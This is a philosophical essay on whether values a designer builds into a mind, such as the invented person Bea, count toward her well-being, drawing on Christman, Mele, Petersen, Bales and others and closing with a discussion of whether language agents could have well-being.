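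Any requirement on how people come by their values has to be one that ordinary people can meet. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that nobody is self-made, since we can't explain anyone's values without mentioning what influenced them. He also thinks that nearly every judgment about a person's welfare presumes that her values are in some important sense her own. If he is right, a theory of well-being needs to explain what makes them hers.

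### Informed and autonomous happiness

Sumner makes such an account part of well-being itself. He equates well-being with authentic happiness, so a person's life goes well if she is satisfied with it and her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Her satisfaction is informed if it doesn't depend on mistakes about how she is living. It is autonomous if she judges her life by her own standards rather than ones she got from indoctrination or similar conditioning.

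Ana's satisfaction is both informed and autonomous. Bea's is informed too, because she knows who made her and why she loves the river. It is harder to decide whether hers is autonomous. Indoctrinators usually discourage questions, and Bea's maker didn't. But he chose every standard she has, which gave him more control than most indoctrinators have. Sumner was thinking of people conditioned by their societies, and his autonomy requirement doesn't clearly settle the case of someone who began with her standards in place.

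Greg Bognar has argued that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme subjectivism, in which the person's own verdict on her life is final. The danger arises if she also decides which facts are relevant. Suppose Ana learns that a friend has been mocking her translations for years. She may conclude that those years went worse than she had thought, or she may not care. If it is up to her whether the discovery matters, the condition only requires her to know the facts before she gives her verdict. And if Bea may decide which influences on her standards are acceptable, she meets the condition on influences as soon as she says that she doesn't mind hers.

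Sumner could instead specify the relevant facts and the acceptable influences without consulting the person. That would give him a real test, and it would be compatible with his weaker requirement that welfare depend at least in part on the subject's attitudes. But he would then have to say which influences are unacceptable and why.

### Would she have resisted?

Christman tries to do this by looking at how a desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes his three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she didn't resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, nothing that inhibits self-reflection caused her lack of resistance. Third, her reflection is free of self-deception and minimally rational, which for Christman mainly means free of glaring inconsistencies.

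He looks at development because he thinks agreement among a person's attitudes can't be enough. In a note, he observes that manipulators could give someone a perfectly integrated set of desires. He adds that requiring coherence over her whole life wouldn't help, because they could manipulate her entire life coherently too.

Christman's test does exclude one person who met all the structural requirements. Suppose somebody slips the strongest pill into Arneson's coffee. He would have fought to keep his love for Sam if he had been able to watch it dissolving, so his love of reading isn't autonomous on Christman's view, even though nothing in his present attitudes counts against it.

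Ana passes easily. When she thinks about how she failed at something else and drifted into translation, she finds nothing she would have wanted to stop. Bea's case is stranger, because her love of the river didn't develop during her life. She didn't resist its development, but only because she didn't exist yet. If that is enough to pass, then anyone a designer makes from scratch passes, whatever values the designer chooses.

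We could ask whether Bea would have resisted if she could have watched her maker at work, but the answer depends on what she valued while watching. If she had no values, she would have had no reason to object. If she had the values she has now, she would probably have been pleased, since he was about to create somebody who loves rivers. So the test either has no answer in her case or she passes it.

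### Influences that have to stay hidden

Another condition grew out of Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox can't reach the grapes, decides they are sour, and stops wanting them. Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation and thought it bad for autonomy. He didn't object to character planning, in which a person deliberately trains herself to want what she can get. Yet both processes fit a person's wants to her options, and Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster never found a principled difference between them.

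The fox's change of mind can't threaten his autonomy simply because it is unconscious. People get hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and they are no less autonomous for it. A person also isn't autonomous just because her higher-level desires shape her lower-level ones. Marilyn Friedman described a woman who was brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. If we side with her higher-level wish, we side with her upbringing against the one part of her that still resists it.

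Colburn holds that autonomy is deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. A person decides for herself that something is valuable only if she is disposed to judge it valuable when she reflects, and her reflection is independent. He argues that covert influence destroys this independence. An influence is covert if it explains her commitment only as long as she doesn't know about the influence.

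His clearest example, borrowed from Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. A woman in the audience wants ice cream and assumes this is because it is delicious. If she learns about the advertisements, she might still want some, but the advertisements can no longer be the whole explanation. Either she has her own reasons for wanting it, or she comes to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach. Character planning doesn't depend on such ignorance. A woman who is always hungry may deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food, and she can explain exactly what she is doing.

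Colburn compares a person's own explanation of her commitment with the one an observer would give. Ana says she cleans the river because she loves it, and an observer who knew her would say much the same. Bea says she loves it too, and adds that her maker gave her that love. An observer would have nothing to add, so the influence on her isn't covert.

If Bea's maker had told her nothing, she would be more like the woman in the cinema. She would think she loved the river because of its beauty, while an observer would trace her love to a decision in a laboratory. By Colburn's standard, her love might then lack independence until someone told her the truth. This gives designers a reason to be open with the people they make. But Colburn says only that independence requires the absence of covert influence, not that this is enough, so we can't conclude that Bea is independent just because she knows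 the truth.

Elster also objected to adaptive preferences because the source of the change isn't in the person. This objection seems to apply to the grass counter even if the groundskeeper tells her everything. He has a lawn to offer and fits her wants to it, so he does for her what a character planner does for herself. But he didn't change her preferences, because she had none before.

Colburn mentions someone who has failed to reshape his own wants and asks an expert in covert persuasion to do it for him. The result can still count as character planning because he knowingly chose to use the expert's methods, even though the methods themselves are hidden. The grass counter had no say in the plan that shaped her values, even if she knows everything about it.

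### Ann and Beth

Lack of consent is central to Alfred Mele's cases of manipulation. In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who loves her work. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after thinking carefully about her life, cares about many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires people to secretly erase Beth's competing values overnight and implant Ann's. The next morning Beth is as devoted to philosophy as Ann, yet Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous in her devotion. If he is right, their histories must account for the difference.

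In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) uses a harsher version, in which a woman who has worked hard to become exceptionally kind wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. He thinks most people will feel that she isn't responsible for what she does that morning. He proposes that someone isn't responsible for an action if all of the following are true.

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
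2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Manipulators recently and suddenly transformed her values without her consent, so that the action became attractive to her, and she isn't responsible for the manipulation.
4. As a result, she is able to act otherwise only because of implanted values that are radically unlike her old ones, or she can't bring herself to act otherwise at all.

Suppose that Arneson drinks the doctored coffee and leaves Sam the next day. He plausibly meets all four conditions and so isn't responsible. Bea meets none of them, since she had no earlier values for anyone to transform. Mele calls his requirement negative because it requires only that a person *lack* a certain kind of past, so someone with no past at all satisfies it.

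A theorist who wants to distinguish Bea from Ana therefore needs a positive requirement that a person have the right kind of past. Mele does not adopt one because of his example of Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult, with beliefs, desires and values already in place and a robust ability to shed any of them. He argued in 1995 that, other things being equal, nothing prevents Athena from having her values autonomously from her first moment.

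Athena may not be possible. According to the philosopher Donald Davidson, a being who appeared in this way would have no thoughts, because thoughts get their content partly from a causal history. But Mele also imagines people he calls minutelings, who would avoid this objection. Their makers grow an unconscious human body, copy a real person's psychology into it, and wake it for at most a minute. Bea's maker copied Ana's values, so Bea resembles a minuteling with a much longer life expectancy. Mele is agnostic about whether a minuteling is responsible for its first decision.

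John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza do defend a positive requirement, that a person must come to see herself as an agent and as a fair target for praise and blame, and must base this self-image on evidence in an appropriate way. Mele doubts that the source of the self-image matters so much. He describes Phil, a kind man who has concluded from philosophical arguments that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night surgeons give Phil the opposite belief. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him credit just because surgeons gave him that belief.

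Phil's surgeons implanted something without his consent, just as the dean's experts did with Beth. But Phil keeps his old concern for his neighbors, while Beth loses what she cared about most. This suggests that we react to Beth's case as we do largely because of what the experts erased. If a brain tumor had changed her in the same way, her friends would still feel that she had lost a great deal. A case like Bea's keeps the planning but removes the earlier self, and even Mele, who has defended the importance of history for three decades, has no settled verdict on it. His cases are therefore much weaker evidence about a mind that somebody built whole.

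### Approval that a designer builds in

Bea knows how she came by her values and has no objection, which seems to matter. Robert Young proposed a similar test, in which we make a person aware of the processes that formed her desires and see whether she can still identify with those desires or free herself from the ones she would prefer not to have.

In another note, Christman raises an obvious problem for this disclosure test. If the conditioning was strong enough, it may also have fixed the person's attitude to being conditioned, so that she still identifies with the desire after learning where it came from. A designer who gives Bea a love of the river could easily also make her grateful to whoever gave it to her.

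Christman's conditions exclude anything that inhibits self-reflection, so they rule out cases where the designer gets the designed person's approval by stopping her from thinking. They don't rule out a case where she thinks clearly but approves because she has a grateful temperament. It would be hard to fix this by listing forbidden methods. Christman argues that for any process we describe as destroying autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way.

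A better approach is to ask how much her approval tells us. Suppose we don't know whether Bea's maker treated her decently, and think it equally likely that he did or didn't. If she would approve with probability 0.9 either way, her approval is worthless as evidence. But suppose she would approve with probability 0.9 if he had treated her decently and only 0.3 if he hadn't. Then the probability that he did, given that she approves, is

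$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

We can try to find out which kind of person she is by asking how she would feel about other origins. Her maker might have wanted free labor for a company that sells river water, or he might have made forty women like her and destroyed the ones who preferred lakes. If she would be just as grateful in every case, we shouldn't rely on her gratitude. If some of these stories horrify her and others don't, she is judging her origin and not merely welcoming it.

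Her maker also gave her this power of judgment, but if it is real, he risked her using it to condemn him. Ana, too, judges her upbringing by standards she partly owes to it, and it is hard to see what more we could want from her.

### Nobody chooses her first values

We could avoid the problem of built-in approval by requiring that a person create her own values, but no one, including Bea, would meet that requirement.

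Suppose a value is a person's own only if she formed it through her own judgment. To judge what is worth caring about, she has to rely on values she already has, and these must be her own too, or the judgment wouldn't be hers. Ana's love of translation depends on a love of language she had at twenty, which depends on something she cared about at eight. If we go back far enough, we reach values she acquired before she could judge anything. Those values weren't her own by this standard, so neither were the values she later based on them. Robert Noggle calls this the paradox of self-creation.

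Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, notes that culture, family and friends can influence a person's values so much that it seems doubtful whether she governs her own life when she lives by them. Copp finds it ironic that without such influences, she might have had no values to govern her life by.

The natural response is to give up the demand. Mele makes a parallel argument about moral responsibility. Newborn babies aren't responsible for anything. If they grow into children who are responsible for some of what they do, then at some point a child must be responsible for an action without having been responsible for anything before it. So unless nobody is ever responsible for anything, a person can be responsible for an action without already being responsible for any part of the state of mind that produced it. In the same way, if anyone has values of her own,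 some of them must have become hers without her having chosen them.

Mele thinks a weaker claim might be true, namely that someone with no responsibility for her state of mind lacks *full-blown* responsibility for what she does. A historical theorist could similarly say that Bea's values are hers, but less fully than Ana's are. This is reasonable, but Ana's first values were no more fully hers than Bea's are now, and the difference between the two women would shrink as Bea tested and revised her values.

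The origin of a person's first values may still matter even though nobody controls it. Michael McKenna has defended the claim that moral responsibility doesn't depend on history, a view he also attributes to Frankfurt, Watson and others. As Mele reports, McKenna more recently suggested that how children acquire their first values makes no difference, because it is luck either way. He adds that some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's ability to act morally at all.

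Mele replies with the case of Mickey, a nice little boy who is about to become responsible for his actions. Manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him. Mele explains that although Mickey wasn't yet responsible for his niceness, he had already learned something from the consequences of his behavior, and without the manipulators he would have been very unlikely to do anything nasty that morning.

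This is convincing about Mickey, but the manipulators have again overwritten someone's existing values. Mele adds that he would say the same about Mickey while leaving open whether someone with no past could be responsible for her first actions.

### Keeping a value

A person might also make a value her own by what she does after she gets it. *Beyond History* argues that a person must maintain a value autonomously as well as develop it autonomously. Mele found a similar gap in Christman's conditions, which required rationality only when a person reflected on how a desire had developed. Someone could have met those conditions and since lost the ability to think rationally about the desire. Christman told Mele in a letter that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well.

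If what matters is how a person maintains her values, Bea's are likely to count as her own. Over the next twenty years she will repeatedly decide whether to go on translating, and each time she will be able to stop. Athena is an extreme case, since she can drop a value the moment she wants to. But few people can do this. Ana couldn't stop loving her friends at will, and if we required this ability of everybody, hardly anyone's values would be their own.

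Rosati's view also concerns the future, because she ties a person's good to their capacity for autonomy, which people exercise in ordering their aims. On a view like hers, a life could be worse for someone if it gave them no chance to use this capacity. Bea has hardly used hers so far, but her values leave her plenty to decide, such as which poems to translate and whether to give up a weekend for the river.

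The grass counter has fewer chances to exercise autonomy, since her temperament always leads her back to the lawn. If Rosati is right that autonomy is part of what makes a life good for a person, this may be a reason to think the grass counter's life is poorer. But that reason depends on how little room she has to shape her life, so it would apply equally to someone who had the same narrow temperament naturally.

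### Is this about well-being or about something else?

So far we have assumed that fulfilling a value does a person less good if she didn't come by it autonomously. But Mele's requirement concerns moral responsibility, and Colburn's concerns autonomy. Neither philosopher argues that a value that fails his test contributes nothing to a person's well-being.

Arneson rejects the assumption. He thinks a desire matters because of whether it serves the person's good, not because of where it came from. If a love of music makes someone's life better, it does so whether she got it from a teacher, an accident or an advertisement. This is easier for Arneson to say than for a value-fulfillment theorist, because he thinks some things are good for people whatever they want, and he can judge desires by that independent standard. A value-fulfillment theorist thinks a person's good comes from her values,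 so can't use the same method to decide which values count.

Still, even someone who accepts a value-fulfillment theory has good reasons to doubt the assumption. Mickey was fond of his playmate before he was responsible for anything, and an afternoon together was good for him even then. So a value can matter to someone's well-being before he is autonomous at all. A defender might reply that the condition applies only to people capable of autonomy. But then Mickey's friendship, which he never chose in any demanding sense, might stop benefiting him once he became capable of choosing.

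Beth's case also looks different when we ask about her well-being. The dean did her terrible harm by destroying most of what she cared about. But suppose nobody can undo this, and a year later she finishes a difficult paper and is delighted with it. Her friends may still mourn the old Beth and want the dean in prison, but it would be strange for them to think that finishing the paper did her no good, or to hope that her next one failed.

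Discounting designed values would also have the unwelcome effect of making failures count less. Bea's four values have a combined importance of 14, and when they are 95 percent fulfilled, her score on the additive formula is 12.6. Giving them half weight because a designer chose them would lower her score to 6.3, which may seem fair given her origin. But suppose a factory poisons the river, her garden dies, her translations fail and her friends betray her. Bea would score only −7, while Ana would score −14 for the same disasters. If we gave designed values no weight, none of this would be bad for Bea.

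Bea's misery would be bad for her whatever produced it, but value-fulfillment theorists think that some failures also harm people who never find out about them. If Ana's friends secretly despise her, she doesn't have the friendships she values, and her life is going worse than she thinks. Bea could be in the same position and also feel no pain. It is hard to believe that her friends' contempt matters only half as much because her values were designed in a laboratory.

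A historical condition is about whether a value is really hers, and it is the same value whether she succeeds or fails. To discount her successes but count her failures in full, we would need a further reason to think that her maker's choice reduces the benefit of success but not the harm of failure, and none of these conditions provides one.

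## How does designing a mind's values differ from raising a child?

Even if fulfilling her values does Bea as much good as it does Ana, Bea's maker may have done something wrong. Most people would feel uneasy about someone deciding what another person will love. But Ana's parents shaped her too. They gave her their genes, read her poems before she could ask for any, and scolded her when she lied. If they did nothing wrong, we need to know what Bea's maker did that they didn't.

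### The Person-o-Matic

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks there may be no important difference. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), he defends making robots who are people in every morally relevant sense and who are designed to want to do chores we find unpleasant. He insists that the maker build these desires in from scratch, because it is plainly wrong to rewrite an existing person's desires. He agrees that slavery is wrong, but argues that these robots would not be slaves because they would be doing what they want rather than working against their will.

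In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic. Some of its buttons make an ordinary baby from a couple's DNA. Others make someone who takes unusual pleasure in mathematics, or who likes nothing better than helping people. The most controversial buttons make someone whose great joy is freshly folded laundry. Petersen goes through the buttons and asks which ones it would be wrong to press.

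1. Natural selection might one day produce people with an inborn passion for mathematics. They would be as free as we are, and it wouldn't be wrong to have such a child.
2. The machine could make a molecular duplicate of one of these people.
3. If two people are exactly alike, one can't be less free than the other just because of how she came into existence.
4. So the duplicate is as free as the child, and making her doesn't rob her of autonomy.

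He then argues that the content of a desire doesn't affect how freely someone pursues it, so a person with a built-in love of laundry is as free as one with an equally strong built-in love of sculpture. He also thinks a desire can belong to whoever has it even if it didn't arise naturally. Breeders designed Labradors to enjoy fetching, but the desire to fetch is still the dog's own, and fetching is part of what makes its life go well.

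Anyone who accepts a historical condition on autonomy will reject step 3. Petersen's best reply is that if we learned that God had designed us, we wouldn't conclude that we had never been people.

But even if step 3 is right, it doesn't follow that the two makers behaved equally well. A tourist and a stalker might take identical photographs of a woman at her window, and only the stalker has wronged her. Similarly, two people could be equally free even though only one of their makers did anything wrong.

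Petersen's dilemma for Kantians has a similar gap. Either the laundry robot is capable of autonomy, in which case we respect its ends by letting it do laundry, or it isn't, in which case we can't wrong it any more than we can wrong a washing machine. Both options concern how we treat the robot once it exists, so a Kantian could still object to somebody having chosen its ends to suit himself when designing it.

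Petersen isn't sure of his own conclusion. He sometimes still feels that there is "something ethically fishy here", and he warns that people who would benefit from robot servants would have a strong incentive to believe that making them was fine.

### A child can answer back

Maciej Musiał denies that designers are in the same position as parents. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019), he adapts an argument that Jürgen Habermas used against genetic enhancement. A girl whose father wants her to take over the farm can argue with him or move to the city, or she may learn to want the farm and take it over. A designed person has her designer's expectations built in before she can object, so they are harder for her to reject.

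Nature also gives people traits they would rather not have. John Danaher, who writes the blog, is shorter than he would like to be, but he doesn't blame his parents or question his autonomy. Musiał would say this is because nobody intended him to be short. Someone whose parents had chosen her height would know she was living up to their wishes.

Musiał also thinks that design threatens equality. A person designed for a purpose depends on her maker in a way that he doesn't depend on her, and she knows that other people have no such purpose. If God designed everyone for a purpose, as religious believers may think, then everyone is at least in the same position.

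Danaher doubts that natural causes give us authorship of our own lives. We usually can't name anyone who gave us a particular desire, because its causes are too tangled, but that doesn't make the desire more authentically ours. He concedes that it might be disconcerting to learn that someone had made you to do their ironing, but he thinks this problem would go away if your maker gave you intelligence, foresight and imagination and left you to decide what to do with them.

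I think Musiał is right that a child's ability to answer back matters, though less for freedom than he suggests. A two-year-old can't debate her parents about honesty, and Bea can argue with her maker now. The difference is that Ana's reactions affected her upbringing as it happened. When she cried at piano lessons, her parents could stop the lessons. Bea's maker had to get everything right without her reactions to help.

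### Makers who steer too much

Bartek Chomanski argues that it would be wrong to design servants with an overwhelming desire to serve, because someone who builds such a desire into another person is too ready to arrange that person's choices to suit himself. Chomanski calls this vice manipulativeness. He thinks making such servants would be wrong even though it might do more good than harm. He also grants that on some accounts they could be fully autonomous, provided that they could reflect on their desires and perhaps change them.

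People can have this vice without making anyone less free. Suppose a father wants a doctor for a son-in-law and secretly arranges for his grown daughter to meet as many doctors as possible. She may freely fall in love with one of them and be very happy, but her father has still meddled in something that was none of his business.

Musiał (2024), in *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?*, thinks this argument rules out designing far more than servants, including people with only a mild built-in wish to work and plenty of other interests. Parents can respect a child's ability to reason by explaining things and trying to persuade her, but a designer can't do this with someone who doesn't exist yet. The designer could avoid this problem by letting an algorithm pick the new person's desires at random, but then the options might have to include even a desire to hurt people.

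This is a strange conclusion, and Musiał allows that avoiding serious harm might justify some manipulativeness. If a mother could ensure that her child had no taste for cruelty, but rolled dice instead so that nobody could accuse her of steering, she would be a worse parent for it. So whether design is objectionable must depend on what the maker uses control for, as well as how much control the maker has.

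### Willing servants

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that designing an artificial mind to be a willing servant can impair its autonomy. A willing servant is created to satisfy our desires, wants to do so, and has no contrary desires. To make the case as favorable to the makers as he can, Bales supposes that the servants enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, and may leave whenever they like. He assumes that a person's autonomy depends partly on her history and partly on her relations with others. These assumptions are controversial, and he doesn't try to settle them.

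Bales thinks the content of the servant's desires is a problem in itself. She vacuums because someone wants a clean room and cooks because someone wants dinner. All her desires derive from other people's, so she hardly governs herself. Bales compares her with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Unlike the servant, even this wife has some wants of her own. Bales thinks the servant lacks self-respect because she doesn't respond to her own value as an agent.

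This doesn't apply to the grass counter. She loves counting for its own sake and would carry on if the groundskeeper lost interest in his lawn. The same goes for Petersen's laundry lover. To criticize their makers, Bales needs a different argument, about why these people have their desires. If a maker gives someone her desires because they serve his interests, he treats her as a tool. Bales thinks this impairs her autonomy whatever the desires are.

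He doesn't object to all design, and he doubts Musiał's view that intentionally choosing someone's desires is enough to impair her autonomy. He suspects that a designed person can be autonomous if her maker had her flourishing in mind and left her substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it. Bea might well meet both conditions.

Bales also considers a test he finds in Mele's work, under which a maker compels a desire if the person can't in practice get rid of it. Humans may have a few desires like that, such as hunger, but they can shed many others. A mere servant has no other desires that could lead her to stop serving. By this test, it would be wrong to make the grass counter, if counting is all she cares about, but not to make Bea, who could give up translation for the cello.

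### Comparing parents and designers

Parents and designers can differ in how precisely they control the result, whom they mean to benefit, whether the person they create can later change her values, and whether they stay in control of her. Some of these differences affect only how we should judge the maker, while others also affect how well the person's life goes.

A designer can control a mind's values much more precisely than parents can control a child's. Suppose a hundred couples try to raise violinists. Five get a child who loves the violin, and most of the rest get a child who resents years of practice. A designer makes a hundred people, and all of them love the violin. He is more responsible for how they turn out than the parents are. Chomanski thinks that makers would be manipulative even if their creations had only an 80 percent chance of choosing to serve, though he admits that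 any threshold may be arbitrary. But precise control doesn't by itself make anyone's life go worse, and the designer's violinists are better off than most of the couples' children.

Parents usually hope to benefit the child, although some have had children mainly to get an heir or a farmhand. A designer may be thinking only of his customers. Petersen argues that using someone as a means is permissible if you also respect her ends, as we do when we buy bread from a shopkeeper. But the shopkeeper chose to sell bread, whereas the laundry lover's maker gave her an end that was useful to him. This bears on whether he wronged her, but it affects her well-being only indirectly, in that a selfish designer has little reason to give her anything that doesn't help her work. He might leave out friendship, for instance, or let her wear out early.

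Whether someone can change her values matters for both her well-being and her maker's conduct. Petersen thinks that a designed person could reason her way out of her desires, as Gandhi reasoned his way out of eating, and that making her do the work she was designed for would then be slavery. Danaher suggests that she could have herself reprogrammed. But if she wholeheartedly wants to iron, she won't want to be reprogrammed, however easy it is.

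An inflexible person is in trouble when the world changes. Recall Cal, whose only value is keeping the town clock accurate and who scores 14 on the additive formula. If the town demolishes the clock, his score falls to −14 and stays there until he stops caring. If the river dies, Ana's score falls from 5.6 to

$$0.7 \times 11 - 0.3 \times 11 - 3 = 1.4$$

because she still fulfills her other values, with a combined importance of 11, to 70 percent. If she eventually stops caring about the river, she recovers to 4.4. A maker who gives someone a single fixed value therefore exposes her to a disaster that most parents would try to spare a child.

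Petersen sees part of this problem. He says that if people stopped wearing clothes, we would owe the laundry lovers some unnecessarily dirty ones to wash. That would help if they just love washing, but it would only fool them if they value providing people with clean clothes to wear.

A designer might keep the power to switch off or rewrite the mind he created, whereas most parents lose control of their children by the time they are twenty. Petersen opposes keeping that power because he thinks nobody can own a person. In his view, paying to have a robot made should give the buyer no more rights over it than paying an obstetrician gives parents over a baby.

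Continuing control is clearly relevant to whether the maker is acting wrongly. It may also lower the person's well-being, even if the maker never uses it. Raibley thinks that people are doing better if they are stably disposed to succeed, and Bea isn't very stable if her maker could replace her love of the river on a whim. She would be worse off than Ana in this respect, but her maker could fix this at any time by giving up his power over her, without changing her values or her past.

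### Wronged without being worse off

People can wrong us without making our lives go worse. Bales describes a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom. He wrongs her even if she enjoys her dinner just as much.

The same could be true of a maker. According to Petersen, the laundry lover can't complain that her maker should have made her a sculptor, because the sculptor would have been somebody else. He allows that it might be wrong to make the laundry lover instead of the sculptor, if her life would contain less well-being. But if her maker can make both, making the laundry lover too just adds another worthwhile life.

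Petersen admits that accepting such additions is the most controversial step toward what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which holds that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

The point about the buttons implies only that Bea, the laundry lover, isn't worse off than she would otherwise have been, since she wouldn't otherwise exist. Her life could still be going worse than that of Ana, the sculptor. Similarly, suppose a couple could have had a healthy child only by conceiving a different one. Their sick daughter can't say that they should have given her better health, but she is still in pain.

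But a wrong in Bea's making doesn't show that her life is worse, either. Imagine that her maker has died and historians have found two diaries, one of them forged. In one, he says he wanted to give somebody a wonderful life. In the other, he says he wanted a cheap way to clean a river. On Bales's view, we need to know which diary is genuine before we can say whether her maker impaired her autonomy. It would be odd if we also needed to know this to say how well the last twenty years have gone for her. Her translations and friendships are just as good either way.

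To get from the maker's wrong to a lower level of well-being, we need a further premise. Bales supplies one when he says that autonomy is a central good of a life well lived. The argument would then be:

1. Bea's maker chose her desires because they served his interests.
2. This impairs her autonomy.
3. Autonomy is good for a person in itself, whether or not she values it.
4. So, other things being equal, her life goes less well than it would for someone whose autonomy was intact.

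A value-fulfillment theorist will object to step 3 because it counts autonomy as good for Bea whatever her attitude to it. The theorist could accept a weaker version, on which autonomy benefits people who value it. But a designer could then avoid the problem by creating someone who doesn't value autonomy.

I also worry that steps 2 and 3 may be about different kinds of autonomy. When we think autonomy is good for people, we usually mean being able to choose a career, leave a bad marriage or refuse an order. Bea can do all of these. If her maker's selfish motive impairs her autonomy in some further sense, we need a separate reason to believe that autonomy in that sense is good for her.

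Chomanski's argument has even less bearing on well-being, since it concerns a vice in the maker, and Chomanski grants that the creation might be autonomous and unharmed. Petersen (2016) argues in *Is it good for them too?* that designing a robot to serve people sexually may be very good for the robot. One could accept this and still think that nobody should build such a robot.

### Which artificial minds could have well-being?

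Bea is a person by stipulation, so she has well-being. It is much less clear whether any existing artificial system does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some may. They focus on language agents, which add a memory and a planning routine to a language model. In a 2023 experiment, researchers put such agents in a simulated town and gave each a written backstory that included its goals. The agents recorded what they observed, used the model to draw conclusions about their own values and relationships, and planned each day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there.

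Whether this agent has well-being depends on which theory of well-being is right. If well-being is pleasure and pleasure is a distinctive feeling, it probably doesn't. But many philosophers think an experience is pleasant because the person wants it, and on that view an agent like this might feel pleasure, perhaps after a small change to its design. The desire theory gives a stronger case that the agent has well-being, because on most accounts something is a desire if it plays the right role in producing behavior, as the agent's written goal does. Objective list theories also support this conclusion, because language agents can arguably reason, know things and achieve things.

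Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the common objection that nothing can be good or bad for a being without consciousness. They imagine a being that acts just like a human but experiences nothing, and then give it one unchanging experience of a white visual field. It is hard to believe that this experience makes its satisfied desires start to matter. This is a good argument against a consciousness requirement that any experience at all would meet. It is weaker against the view that a being must be able to feel something about what it wants, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also reject.

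They don't claim to have proved that language agents have well-being, but they think even a modest chance calls for caution. If there were a 10 percent chance that the figure in a video was a real person and not a robotic dummy, it would be wrong to press a button that might torture him just to win ten dollars.

Valuing something requires more than desiring it. The party planner has a goal that guides its actions, and it can produce judgments about what matters to it. But someone who values a party will also be disappointed if nobody comes, and it is doubtful that this agent could feel disappointment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves allow that artificial agents may lack emotions.

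They also consider Heathwood's view that satisfying a desire benefits you only if you are genuinely attracted to its object. They suggest that an agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning from its basic goals. But choosing an action this way does not amount to valuing it. An enraged driver can reason carefully about how to catch the man who cut him off and later be ashamed of it.

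Language models on their own may not even qualify as having desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that such models' desires are stable enough to make the models agents, and measurements of models' preferences have given mixed results.

A value-fulfillment theorist shouldn't conclude that a being without values has no well-being, since infants clearly have well-being and Raibley also gives some weight to mere desires. If the party planner has desires, it might benefit a little from a successful party even though it can't value one.

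Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a condition that separates designing a mind from operating one. A marionette has no desires, however complicated its movements, because we can explain each movement only by mentioning the puppeteer's thoughts about it. Bea's maker gave her a love of the river, but we can explain why she went there last Saturday without mentioning any thoughts he had about that trip. If he had decided all her actions, then on this view she would have no desires, and there would be nobody whose life he could make better or worse.

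## Would a demand for healthy agency or worthwhile aims exclude bad designs?

A maker can build a person badly and still leave her to choose her own actions. Cal, who cares about nothing but the town clock, seems to be an example. Requiring coherence, stability and reflective endorsement doesn't exclude him, and it is doubtful that his origin counts against him. Perhaps a theory of well-being should also require that a person function well as an agent, or that what she cares about be worth caring about. Raibley added a requirement of healthy agency because his original theory implied too high a level of well-being for three people, none of them designed.

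### Three people who get what they value

Lynn, who disowns her attraction to women, succeeds in never acting on it. The woman with anorexia keeps her weight down and experiences this as self-control. Claudia, the lawyer who would rather be rich than happy, is rich. On the additive formula, each gains some well-being whenever she succeeds.

Raibley thinks the formula goes wrong about all three. It implies that Lynn's friends would do her good by helping her stay away from women. It is compatible with anorexia being bad for the other woman overall, since anorexia deprives her of other things she values, but it still implies that she really benefits each time she skips a meal. Raibley finds this worrisome, because she would be better off losing the desire than satisfying it. He also objects that the formula makes Claudia's life look rather good even though her work makes her unhappy, but he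 doesn't claim that her life is a disaster.

### Counting what makes success possible

Raibley's first change is to count a person's dispositions as well as what actually happens to her. One of the two objections he considers is that the parts of well-being should be things people want for their own sake, whereas people mostly want dispositions such as health and good sense as means to something else. Raibley replies that even if we want well-being for its own sake, we may not want each of its parts that way. Someone can want to speak French for its own sake without wanting to learn its irregular verbs for their own sake.

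The other reason is that a self-interested person has no cause to care about what merely might have happened, because she will never experience it. Raibley answers that we seldom know which of several possible futures we will get, so it makes sense to care how we would do in each of them. He suggests that this uncertainty may have shaped our concept of well-being, especially as doctors use it. This answer works better for someone looking ahead than for someone looking back. If a woman's weak heart never troubles her and she dies at ninety, it isn't obvious that the trouble it could have caused made her life worse.

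The revised theory then goes as follows.

1. A person's well-being depends on whether she realizes her values through her own activity and on whether she is stably disposed to do so.
2. Certain states underlie that disposition. They include physical and mental health, happiness in the sense of a lasting emotional condition, rationality, good judgment, and emotions that respond suitably to success and danger.
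3. These states are therefore part of well-being itself, and not just means to it.

Step 3 is the controversial one, because something can underlie an activity without being part of what it produces. A violinist's strong fingers, for example, underlie her playing but aren't part of the music. Raibley's view is more plausible if we think of well-being as like health, since a person with no resistance to infection is unwell even before she catches anything.

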